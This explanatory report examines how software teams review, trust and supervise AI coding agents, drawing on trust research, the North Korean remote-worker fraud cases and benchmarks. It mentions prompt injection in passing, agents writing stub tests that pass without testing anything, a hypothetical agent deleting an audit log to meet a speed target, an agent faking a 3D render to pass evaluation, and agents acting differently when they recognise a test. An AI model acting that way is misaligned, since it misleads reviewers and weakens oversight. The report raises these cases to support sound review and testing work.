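# AI Agents as Remote Workers in Software Teams: Trust, Review, Accountability and Supervision

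## What is an AI remote worker, and how does a software team check work today?

A coding agent is an AI system that plans and carries out software tasks by reading files, running commands and writing code. Some companies now give these agents work they used to give to off-site colleagues or contractors. An AI remote worker is a coding agent that does such work for long stretches without a person directing each step. One example is Devin, which its maker, Cognition, advertises as an agent that plans, writes, tests and ships code on its own.

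Software teams had ways of checking remote work long before AI agents did any of that work. Agents' changes now go through much the same stages as people's, so it helps to follow one small change from start to finish, first with a person as its author.

### One change, made by a contractor

Suppose a company sells invoicing software, and customers in Brazil complain that exported invoices show a due date one day early. An engineer on the staff writes a ticket, a short entry in the team's task list, explaining what goes wrong, how to reproduce it and what counts as fixed. She assigns it to a contractor in another city. He has an account on the company's code platform, such as GitHub, has worked with the product for some months, and can message her if the ticket is vague.

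He makes a branch, a separate version of the shared codebase that he can change without affecting anyone else's work. There he finds that the export function reads dates in the wrong time zone, and he fixes it in a dozen lines. He also adds an automated test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Then he opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase that others can check before the team accepts it. The platform shows the removed and added lines below his written explanation of what he did.

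Opening the pull request starts the required checks, which are automated tests that must pass before the change can be merged. A server builds the product with his dozen lines and runs all the tests. If one fails, the platform blocks the change and he goes back to his branch. The tests take little effort to run, but they catch only the faults somebody thought to test for.

Code review is supposed to catch the others. Someone other than the author examines the change. In this case, a colleague asks why he corrected the date in the export function and not at the point where the product stores it. He answers that he tried that first and it broke the reminder emails. Not every review is this thorough. OpenAI's *Building an AI-native engineering team*, a guide for engineering managers, says the average developer spends two to five hours a week on reviews and acknowledges that teams often settle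 for a quick pass on changes that seem small, as a time-zone fix does.

When the colleague is satisfied, she records an approval through her account, stating that the pull request may be merged. Branch protection, a group of platform settings, blocks the change unless it has the approvals and checks the team requires. Teams can set it to ignore an approval from the author. This applies what auditors call separation of duties, the rule that no one person can both make and approve a change.

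The merge then adds the change to the shared codebase, but customers don't get it until the team releases the new version. Before release, the team typically tests that version on a staging environment (a copy of the live system). If the change causes a new problem with invoices, the team can revert the merged change, which means undoing it. The platform's history shows who wrote the dozen lines and who approved them, so an engineer woken at night by the fault knows whom to call.

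### The same change, made by an agent

The stages keep their names when a coding agent is given the same ticket. Anthropic makes the Claude models and builds its software largely with them. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, writes that a developer from a traditional firm would recognise every stage of its process, though each works differently inside.

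The first difference is that the contractor had months of conversations to draw on, while an agent typically starts from the ticket, the codebase and whatever the team has written down for it, often in a file of standing instructions (AGENTS.md in OpenAI's guide, CLAUDE.md at Anthropic). The team therefore has to write down lessons that a contractor would remember. When an agent at Anthropic discovers a new class of bug, for example, the company adds a warning to the relevant file so that later code avoids it. A vague ticket also causes more trouble, because an agent may carry on with a wrong guess where a contractor would have sent a message. OpenAI advises teams to begin with well-specified tasks.

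Anthropic has moved its coding onto remote virtual machines, from which agents can reach only a list of permitted internet addresses. The concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. Some teams add action approval, which means that a person must permit a step, such as running a command, before the agent takes it. This differs from approving a pull request, because a person who allows a command has not accepted the code that the agent later submits.

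The required checks look the same for an agent as for the contractor, but the tests themselves need closer review. The agent, like the contractor, has probably written both the fix and the new test. OpenAI tells engineers to check that the model has not taken shortcuts or written stubs, which are placeholder tests that pass without testing anything. It suggests having the agent write tests as a separate step and confirming that they fail on the old code before work on the feature begins. This is good practice for people too, but a team that has worked with a contractor for months has some idea of whether he does it.

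During review, other agents usually read the change first. At OpenAI, agents may review a pull request several times before a human teammate sees it, though according to the guide, engineers still "own the final review and merge process". Anthropic has gone further, with several review agents, each covering a narrow subject, examining every pull request. It also sorts code changes into risk tiers, which require more or less human approval depending on the harm a mistake could do. Clinton writes both that human engineers own final approval and that Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. These statements are consistent only if an engineer can "own" an approval by being accountable for the system that approves the change, without reading the change.

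Approval is also the step where rules written for people fit an agent worst. The contractor and the reviewer had both looked at the contractor's dozen lines before the merge. If the engineer who wrote the ticket also approves the agent's pull request, only one person has looked at the code, but branch protection will count her approval as coming from someone other than the author unless the platform's settings forbid it. If the agent works through her account, the history may not even show that an agent was involved. An agent identity, meaning an account and credentials that belong to the agent alone, makes the agent's involvement visible in the history but doesn't add a second human reader.

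### Three arrangements

The agent in this example took on a whole task, but engineers also use the same models as assistants inside their code editors. According to OpenAI's guide, early tools suggested the next line, and later ones added a chat window where a developer could ask questions or request a function. The engineer sees each suggestion as it appears, keeps or discards it, and opens the pull request herself. Checking changes little, because the author is still a person who has at least had the chance to read every line.

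When an engineer gives an agent a whole task, she doesn't get that chance until the end. She describes the job, does something else while the agent works for hours, and then reviews the finished change, which often spans many files. According to OpenAI, this work is moving from the developer's own machine to cloud systems where several agents run at once.

In the last arrangement, nobody has to assign the task. The agent has a standing role in the team's channels and starts work when an event or a colleague's message prompts it. When an alert about the live system fires at Anthropic, Claude reads the logs, looks for the cause, writes the incident report and sometimes writes the code for a fix. It cannot release the fix itself, which has to go through a separate agent and a human reviewer. Agents at Anthropic also write to one another on Slack, the workplace chat service, and Clinton calls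 this the norm.

The term "AI remote worker" covers the second and third arrangements but not the editor assistant. Published figures on AI-written code rarely separate the three.

### The "drop-in remote worker"

The comparison with a remote worker goes back at least to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and had since founded an investment firm. He argued that chatbots had much of the raw ability for long projects but were "hobbled" because they could not use a computer as a person does or stay on track while working through a problem. He wrote that removing those obstacles would produce something that looked like a "drop-in remote worker". It would join a company, go through onboarding, message colleagues on Slack, make pull requests, and work alone for the equivalent of weeks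 to finish a big project. He cited Devin as a very early glimpse of this but said he did not know how well it worked.

Aschenbrenner expected that by the end of 2027, AI systems would be able to automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely, though he said the error bars were large. Axios cautioned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that the essay relied on a lot of speculation and projection.

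Within about two years, agents were making pull requests and posting on Slack at large companies. There is less evidence about how long a task they can complete, and nobody has measured this for tasks that take weeks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, estimates the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds about half the time. OpenAI's guide cites METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes for the best models in August 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours (two working days) or more, though METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

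The "drop-in" part of the forecast has held up less well. Aschenbrenner expected intermediate models to need a great deal of tedious integration work and the true remote worker to need very little. Companies are still doing that work. Dina (2026) reports in *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies* that Cognition, the maker of Devin, partnered with McKinsey in November 2026 to bring the tool into large organisations. McKinsey justified the alliance by arguing that spreading the tool across 2,000 developers is "a completely different thing". Today's agents may be the intermediate models, and the end of 2027 has not come, so the forecast could still prove right. But a company deciding now how to check an agent's work has to plan for one that needs a good deal of integration work.

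### Agents on the staff list

BNY, the American bank formerly known as Bank of New York Mellon, treats its AI agents more like staff than most companies do. It began with dozens of agents that had their own logins and direct managers, according to Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails*. They were built on two personas, one that cleaned up code and one that validated payment instructions. The bank's chief executive, Robin Vince, told Axios in *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) that a digital employee, unlike an ordinary agent, can be a bundle of agents and has a login and email address that let it operate inside the bank's systems much as a person would. InvestmentNews's *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) reported 134 digital employees and roughly 48,100 human staff in February 2026,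 or about one digital employee for every 360 people. By the bank's earnings call in April, the number was roughly 140, according to PYMNTS's *BNY's AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026).

Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm* gives the most detail, though Microsoft supplies BNY with cloud computing and AI tools and the article reads like a promotional customer story. The bank's corporate directory lists each digital employee with its own number and avatar, and a human supervisor assigns its tasks and checks its work. BNY is developing a "Digital Employee Agency" to handle onboarding, scorecards and offboarding, and to help managers choose between hiring a person, engaging a contractor and deploying an agent. Michelle O'Reilly, BNY's head of talent, says the right choice is sometimes unclear. In *Les banques de Wall Street multiplient les assistants numériques*, a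 July 2026 Reuters report by Anand and Bautzer, Vince says the human manager of an agent nicknamed Payment Pete trains it, checks the quality of its work and gives it something like a performance review.

Most of the published detail concerns payments. The software example comes from HR Grapevine (2025) and follows almost the same path as the invoicing fix. An agent identifies a flaw in the code, writes the patch and submits it to a manager for approval, without anyone having to write a ticket. BNY also places each copy of a persona within one team, so that no digital employee has broad access to the bank's information. The avatar and nickname are presentation, but the login can show which agent made a change, and the supervisor gives colleagues a person to ask about it.

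Goldman Sachs used the same language about Devin in July 2025, when its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, said it would be "like our new employee", as quoted in IBM's *Meet Devin the AI Software Engineer*. Eleven months later the bank was still "piloting" an autonomous software engineering program, according to American Banker's *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper* (2026). By October 2026 Argenti was talking more about the people, saying that agents make developers into managers of managers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Goldman's Marco Argenti*.

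### How much of the code agents write

Clinton says that Claude accounts for about 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, and that the company's internal version of its Claude Tag product merges more than half of all code. Engineers there ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, which raises the question of who can read it all. PYMNTS reports that AI now writes roughly 40% of code at BNY.

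These figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic sells the model whose work it is counting, and BNY gave its figure while trying to persuade investors that its spending on AI pays off. Neither account defines what counts as written by AI. The term could cover both a suggestion that an engineer accepted in her editor and a pull request that an agent produced without human guidance, so BNY's digital employees may have written little of the 40%. Anthropic's figure for merges is closer to a measure of remote work in the sense used here, because a teammate used to do the merging. Clinton adds that Anthropic logs every automated approval with the reasoning for it and that people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes, though he does not give the sample's size.

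## What does trust between engineers rest on, and how much of it carries over to an agent?

An engineer who approves a colleague's change after a quick look is relying more on the colleague than on her own reading. Checking every line would mean repeating much of his work. Before a team relies on an agent in the same way, it needs to know what that reliance is based on when the author is a person.

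### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect that party to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Researchers have widely adopted this definition.

Trust differs from cooperation and predictability because it involves accepting vulnerability. An employee may cooperate with a co-worker she distrusts if a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. She risks little, so she needs little trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with it. By the same reasoning, if a team merges a change only because its tests would catch any serious fault, it doesn't need to trust the author much.

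Mayer and colleagues argue that trust depends on three qualities people see in the person they might trust. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a gifted analyst may still be the wrong person to call an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do the trusting person good for reasons other than profit, as a mentor does. Integrity is keeping to principles the trusting person finds acceptable. People judge it by how consistent someone's past actions are, what others say about them, and whether their deeds match their words. Someone can have any one of these qualities without the others.

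The trusting person then weighs her trust against the risk of the particular act and goes ahead if the trust is greater. The result changes her view of the other person for next time. His integrity matters most at the start, when she can ask others about him but has seen little of how he treats her. His benevolence matters more as they work together. The article presents these claims as untested propositions and has no data.

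The definition covers only trust in a party that people perceive as acting by choice. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather, but he doesn't trust it in this sense, because he doesn't see it as making choices. A coding agent answers questions, gives reasons and apologises for mistakes, so engineers can easily perceive choice in it, whether or not there is any. They will probably trust agents in the full sense of the definition, but it is harder to say whether they will trust them the right amount.

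### Matching reliance to what the system can do

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, examined that question for autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. They describe failures caused by too much trust and by too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

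Trust is calibrated, in their terms, when it matches what the automation can do. It has good resolution when it rises and falls with capability. If an engineer trusts an agent that completes 60% of her tickets as much as one that completes 95%, her trust has poor resolution. Trust has good specificity when it applies to particular functions and times. She might trust an agent to write tests but not to change the database, and trust it less in the week after its maker replaces the model.

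Lee and See also translate the three human qualities into terms that fit a machine. Ability becomes performance (what the automation does), integrity becomes process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation), and benevolence becomes purpose (why its designers built it). They acknowledge that the last translation is the weakest, because automation has no intentions of its own and can only embody those of its designers. Yet they call loyalty, benevolence and shared values the most fundamental elements of trust between people.

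They were writing about pump controllers, and people may reasonably disagree about whether a language model has something like intentions. The answer makes little practical difference to a software team, because the team cannot reliably check an agent's goodwill either way.

### A colleague

Suppose the reviewer of the time-zone fix had worked with its author for three years. She would have seen him repair things and break them, so she would know that he is careful with dates and careless with error messages. Their shared history would give her trust the specificity that Lee and See recommend, without any measurement. If he came from another team, she would still know some of this from his reputation, because engineers talk about one another.

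He can also explain his choices. When he tells her that correcting the stored date broke the reminder emails, she learns something about the code and that he tried the alternative. If he admits to being unsure about one part and that part later fails, she has reason to take both his doubts and his confidence seriously.

Engineers who review each other's code know each other's standards and have a reason to give the kind of review they would like to receive. Lee and See describe an experiment in which Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had participants run a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant. Some participants could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. How participants thought others saw them affected whether they delegated to the supposed person, but not whether they delegated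 to the machine. This may be because people expect to share responsibility with another person but to bear it alone when a machine does the work.

The colleague could also lose a night's sleep, his team's respect or, eventually, his job over a careless merge. Her trust in him can survive a bad week because it rests on so many things. Lee and See report that trust with several foundations tends to be robust, while trust with only one can be volatile.

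### A contractor

A company has almost none of this on a contractor's first day, and it takes longer to acquire when the contractor is remote. According to research that Lee and See cite, anonymous computer messages worked less well than talking face to face, because people judge trustworthiness from expressions and voices. A team that knows its contractor through tickets and chat messages gets little of this information.

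Companies therefore use substitutes. The company can learn from a reference how he worked for somebody else. A contract states what he must do, and limited access reduces the damage he could do, so the company needs less trust. If the company pays on acceptance, he isn't paid for bad work until he fixes it. If everything else fails, the company can go to court.

Mayer and colleagues cite a description of legal remedies as "weak, impersonal substitutes for trust". They also explain that strong controls can slow the growth of trust, because colleagues may attribute someone's good behaviour to the controls and not to him. Lee and See cite an experiment in which trust fell substantially after researchers removed the binding contracts that had defined people's roles. A client who has closely checked a contractor's work on small tickets for a year therefore knows that he can do such work under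 supervision, but knows less about what he would do with access to the live system.

That is enough for many jobs, since the client wants the date fixed and doesn't need a personal relationship with the contractor. But the substitutes' common weakness is that they mostly assume the client knows who the contractor is.

### When the substitutes fail together

The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) describes how people in the United States helped North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies from about 2021 to October 2024. The scheme used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans. Employers sent laptops to addresses they believed were the workers' homes. Zhenxing Wang and other helpers kept the laptops in their own houses and attached devices that let the workers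 operate them from abroad. He and Kejia Wang also set up shell companies to make the workers appear to be employed by real American businesses. Some of the workers gained access to their employers' source code, and one conspirator obtained export-controlled technical data from a defence contractor.

References failed because the people giving them were mistaken or were part of the fraud. *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX Systems, as saying that a growing number of staffing agencies unknowingly vouch for North Korean tech workers and claim to have completed background checks. In a separate case that the Justice Department announced in June 2025, a Serbian company allegedly hired "Peter Xiao" on the recommendation of an employee it knew as Bryan Cho. Prosecutors say both men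 were North Koreans using false names.

The same indictment shows how limiting access can fail. Prosecutors say Cho and another North Korean won their employers' trust and then received projects that gave them access to virtual currency. Cho allegedly stole about $175,000 some nine months after the Serbian company hired him. His associate had worked for a company in Atlanta for about 15 months when he allegedly took $740,000 by altering the source code of two smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer virtual currency. The defendants were still at large when the department announced the charges. If the allegations are true, both companies did what employers normally do and gave a worker more access as his record grew.

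Paying only for accepted work does not protect an employer from someone whose work is acceptable. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI now finds North Korean workers getting jobs at Western companies and paying freelancers, usually in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria, a fraction of the salary to do the work. The employer may be satisfied with code written by someone it has never heard of.

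The Wangs' scheme cost companies at least $3 million in legal fees, repairs and other damage, but the court ordered only $29,236 in restitution. It also ordered the two men to forfeit $600,000 and sent one to prison for nine years and the other for seven years and eight months. Eight other defendants remain at large. In another case, described in ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms*, companies paid the fake workers more than $250,000 and then spent more than $500,000 auditing and repairing their systems. Even KnowBe4, a cybersecurity company, hired a fake worker, who began loading malware as soon as the company's computer arrived.

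Prosecutors choose which cases to bring, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often remote hiring goes wrong. Most contractors are who they claim to be. But the cases do show that the safeguards are less independent than they look, since one false identity can defeat the reference, the contract and the lawsuit at once.

### An agent

A company that buys a coding agent usually knows which firm supplied it, but that firm can replace the underlying model without changing the agent's name or login. The new model may be better on average but worse at a task the team relies on, and part of the agent's good record comes from the old model. An employer is in a similar position when a contractor secretly passes his tickets to a freelancer.

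An agent earns no wages and has no career, so it can't be motivated to take care by payment on acceptance or the threat of dismissal. Any care it takes comes from its training and instructions. Its maker could lose customers, but one bad merge at one company does the maker almost no harm. The people who assigned and approved the work still have something at stake, as does their employer, subject to liability law.

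Copies of one model also tend to have the same faults. If two human reviewers each miss a certain kind of error one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it one time in a hundred. Two copies of a model with the same individual miss rate may both miss it nearly one time in ten, because they share a blind spot. When a model that misunderstands time zones writes code, the mistake can end up in every export function its copies write that month, whereas a contractor's mistake would be limited to the code he wrote himself.

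Agents also build on one another's work. In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compare this with an old worry about compilers, which turn source code into runnable programs. Anyone who runs such a program relies on a chain of tools they cannot inspect. In the paper's example, one agent writes a design and another writes code from it. A wrong assumption does no harm while the design is under discussion, but once code depends on it, later agents treat it as settled. A developer who approved the design without checking each line now relies on that assumption through code that a different agent wrote. The framework is conceptual, and they have not yet tested it on working teams.

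A contractor who loses some of an engineer's trust over a time-zone error will probably check time zones more carefully next time. If an agent makes the same error, the engineer will remember it but the agent won't, unless its product saves notes or somebody writes the lesson down.

An agent's speed makes all of this worse. A contractor who has misread a convention might submit two faulty changes before a reviewer notices. An agent could submit fifty in the same time, and the team might merge the last of them before it knows how the first one turned out. People build trust by seeing how changes turn out, which still takes as long as it did when people wrote the code.

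An agent can explain its work at length and at any hour, but its explanations are hard to evaluate. If the session that produced the code has ended, a new one may be inferring a plausible reason from the code alone. People do this too, but engineers who have worked with a colleague for three years have seen how often that person's explanations hold up. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that teams assess an agent's use of context and its explanations as well as the correctness of its code. It also warns that a measure of well-calibrated trust for an expert team may not work for newcomers, who are presumably less able to tell a sound explanation from one that is merely fluent.

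People new to a tool also tend to base their initial trust on the wrong evidence. In one experiment that Lee and See review, operators who had read a description of what a machine was for began with a high level of faith in it. In another, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this. A vendor's product page or an enthusiastic colleague could plausibly raise trust in a coding agent in the same way.

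### What a team can find out about an agent

Some evidence is easier to get from an agent than from a person. A team can keep a complete log of the files an agent opened, the commands it ran and the tests that failed before one passed. For a contractor, the team has little beyond his commits and what he remembers of the day. People may also resent close monitoring. Mayer and colleagues cite the suggestion that an employee who feels watched may take it as distrust and retaliate when he gets the chance, which leads his supervisor to watch him more. Logging an agent's commands doesn't carry this risk. But the log records only what the agent did, so the team still has to infer why.

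A team can also give an agent the same ticket fifty times, each time from the same starting point, and count how often the result is right. This would not work as well with a person, who would remember the ticket by the second attempt. Repeating the test is useful because an agent can give different answers to the same request. Pranav V and colleagues list this kind of stability among the properties a team should examine, and suggest that discussions of trust in coding agents have paid it less attention than correctness or transparency.

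A team can also test a review agent before giving it any real responsibility, by planting known faults in a set of changes and seeing which ones it misses. Doing this secretly to a human colleague could drive them away. The team can repeat the test after a model update, which partly answers the worry that the agent's record belongs to an earlier model. But the test covers only faults that somebody thought to plant, and its results are misleading if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

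Aleti, Hoda and Ray (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, propose building review around this kind of evidence. They treat trustworthiness as a property of the system, separate from how people feel about it, and suggest that developers inspect selected signals and justifications instead of all the raw output. The signals a team needs depend on whether a developer will review the agent's work. According to Pranav V and colleagues, when a developer will read a patch before accepting it, the main concerns are whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits the same patch without review, the team also needs to know how bad a failure would be, whether anyone would notice it and how consistently the agent behaves, because the same agent will make the next decision alone.

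A team could end up knowing an agent's abilities better than those of most contractors. But the evidence is much weaker on what the agent will do in situations its instructions don't cover.

### What the ticket leaves out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, start from a long-standing result in economics and law that nobody can write a complete contract, one that states what each party must do, and what follows, in every situation that could arise. People fail to foresee some situations and find others too expensive to describe. Courts cannot verify some behaviour, and sometimes both sides sensibly leave a matter open until they know more. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

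Contracts work despite their gaps because people fill them. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) borrows the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A person paid only to move boxes walks around the vase. She knows that law and custom add implied terms to the agreement, and that the client could charge her for the breakage, dismiss her or tell others about it. She might also feel ashamed. The paper applies the same argument to language models, for which nobody can list all the possible outputs, let alone say in advance how good each one is.

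A software ticket is a small contract of this kind. Suppose the invoicing company asks for the export of a year of invoices to take less than five seconds instead of 40. The required checks time the export and compare the exported file with a correct one. The agent finds that most of the 40 seconds goes on recording in an audit log who exported each invoice. No test covers the log. If the agent removes the logging, the export takes three seconds and passes every check. The company discovers the missing entries months later, when an auditor asks who exported a customer's invoices.

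A contractor would probably have sent a message first. He knows that companies rarely keep audit logs for no reason, and that pointing to the wording of the ticket would not save his reputation. An agent might also ask, or find a way to write the log after the export finishes. It has an advantage over the robot with the boxes, because language models learn from human writing that includes discussions of audit logs. But it may still not apply a norm it knows when the ticket and all the checks favour speed, and it faces none of the consequences that would make the contractor hesitate.

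A stricter speed target could make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by economists who found that rewarding what is easy to measure pulls effort away from what isn't. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores has reason to neglect creative problem-solving, and a garage that rewards mechanics for completed repairs encourages them to recommend unnecessary ones. In the export ticket, the company measures speed in seconds but not whether the log survives.

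The team should add a test for the log. It could also write a standing rule that agents must never remove log entries, but the next ticket may concern a log that has been storing customers' passwords by mistake, and the right fix would be to remove those entries. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make the same point about the vase, which the person carrying the boxes should perhaps break if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need. They think writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want AI systems that can consult norms outside their instructions, as the person carrying the boxes does.

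For now, the nearest equivalent in a software team is for the agent to ask a person. The company could tell the agent to stop and ask before it removes any behaviour that its ticket doesn't cover. That rule has gaps too, but they are smaller, and somebody who knows about the auditor gets a chance to fill them. The number of questions an agent asks would be a poor measure of its judgement, however. In a more speculative passage about advanced systems, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a system could ask often where it already agrees with people and carry on without asking where it doesn't.

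### Is trust between people any better?

Engineers don't always know each other as well as colleagues of three years do. Many approve changes by people they have never met, and a new employee may get approvals in their second week. Reviewers at Vercel, a web-hosting company, have approved changes without leaving a comment. Lee and See cite work suggesting that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, rather than because they have assessed the individual. If people trust one another at work on this basis, it may seem unfair to ask more of an agent.

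This is largely right as a description of software teams. The North Korean cases support it, since more than 100 companies gave jobs and access to people whose real names they didn't know. The fair standard for an agent is how companies actually review and hire.

A light review may not be enough for an agent. Trust in a role depends on the institutions behind it, such as training, hiring and dismissal, and Lee and See note that this trust can collapse when someone turns out not to belong to the category. Calling a product an "AI software engineer" invites people to trust it as they would trust someone in that role, but the product doesn't yet have comparable institutions behind it.

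A reviewer who barely reads a change depends heavily on its author. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to do so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this distinction to human control of AI. A reviewer who approves without reading keeps the formal authority, but the author has made the real decision. A human author has probably run the code, understands it and expects a call if it breaks. When the author is an agent, the same quick approval may mean that no person has understood the change. A team with cursory reviews therefore has more reason to strengthen its tests and trials before it brings in agents, and its human authors would benefit from them too.

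## How far can agents' work be relied on?

A client who hires a contractor mainly wants to know whether the finished work will be usable. The benchmarks that AI companies quote measure something narrower, because programs score most of them, which limits those benchmarks to tasks a program can score. In a smaller number of studies, people have judged agents' finished work as a client, an employer or the maintainers of a shared codebase would.

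### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers an unusually wide range of work. The Center for AI Safety, an American think tank that warns about the dangers of AI, built it with the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and dropped 21 that did not suit a standard test. They then bought samples of past work from 358 experienced freelancers, at an average of $41 each. After several rounds of checking and some additions from outside Upwork, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, product design, data analysis and game development.

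Each project has a written brief, the necessary files and the result a professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the brief and files but cannot talk to the client. Three evaluators compare its result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

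Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement was easy because nearly every submission failed. The researchers expect agreement to drop as agents' work becomes more complex.

At the launch in October 2025, nearly every submission failed. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 out of a total of nearly $144,000. Across all the agents, evaluators marked 46% of the submissions as poor in quality and 36% as incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. About 18% had corrupted files.

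Those results are now badly out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking at 41.3%, or about 99 projects, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reproduces that ranking.

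Better models explain only part of the rise since the launch. By July the Center was also giving each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work before submission. But the November ranking also lists Fable 5.1, at 17.9%, and the score more than doubled from one version to the next. A company may therefore learn little about its current agent from its experience with the previous version.

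For a software team, 41.3% could be too high or too low. The Index leaves out back-end development (work on the part of a product that runs on the company's servers) because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser. It also leaves out jobs that require teamwork or conversations with the client. Much of the work at a company that sells invoicing software would fall under one of these exclusions. At the launch, evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each submission. That is enough time to see that a floor plan doesn't match its sketch, but probably not to discover that an export uses the wrong time zone. On the other hand, the agents could not ask the client questions or revise their work after the client's comments, as a freelancer usually can.

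The Center also tried replacing the evaluators with an AI judge, which would have made the test cheaper. It adjusted the judge until its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators', then tried it on two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's submissions and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. The judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this, and agents are still bad at operating such software.

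The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order. Agents can read code more easily than a 3D scene, so those that review pull requests may be more accurate than this judge. Still, a company that uses one agent to count other agents' successes should have people recheck some of those successes before relying on the total.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran a similar trial on the work of its own staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe giving models regular tasks such as graphic design and planning a research project, and holding the results to the standard they expect of people. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a list of requirements. Epoch also tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra along with four other models. None of the six met its standard for an employee, according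 to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

These tasks come from a single employer, which also wrote the requirements. But anyone who delegates work knows that a result meeting 65% of the requirements isn't yet acceptable, and that somebody has to work out what is missing before they can supply it.

### Pull requests in public repositories

Most research on how agents' code fares in real codebases uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Much of that research uses a curated subset, which *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes as 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. OpenAI's Codex opened 21,799 of them, GitHub Copilot 4,970, Devin 4,827, Cursor 1,541 and Claude Code only 459. The pull requests date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025,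 so they predate the current models by more than a year.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that repositories with at least 500 stars had merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests from agents (61%). *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) looked only at bug fixes and found that people had closed 1,497 of 3,225 (46%) without merging them. The second count excludes Codex, which has a high merge rate, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that fixes are harder for agents than other work.

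*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two studies in which agents' pull requests were merged less often than people's. Li and colleagues found this in popular repositories. Watanabe and colleagues found it when they compared pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code with the same developers' own pull requests in the same projects. The second comparison is more informative because differences between developers or projects cannot explain the result.

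An agent's measured acceptance rate depends heavily on which pull requests a study includes. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives acceptance rates of 83% for Codex, 67% for Cursor, 66% for Claude Code and 45% for Copilot. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) used the same dataset but kept only closed pull requests that someone other than their creator had reviewed or commented on, in repositories with permissive licences. Copilot's acceptance rate in that sample is 68%.

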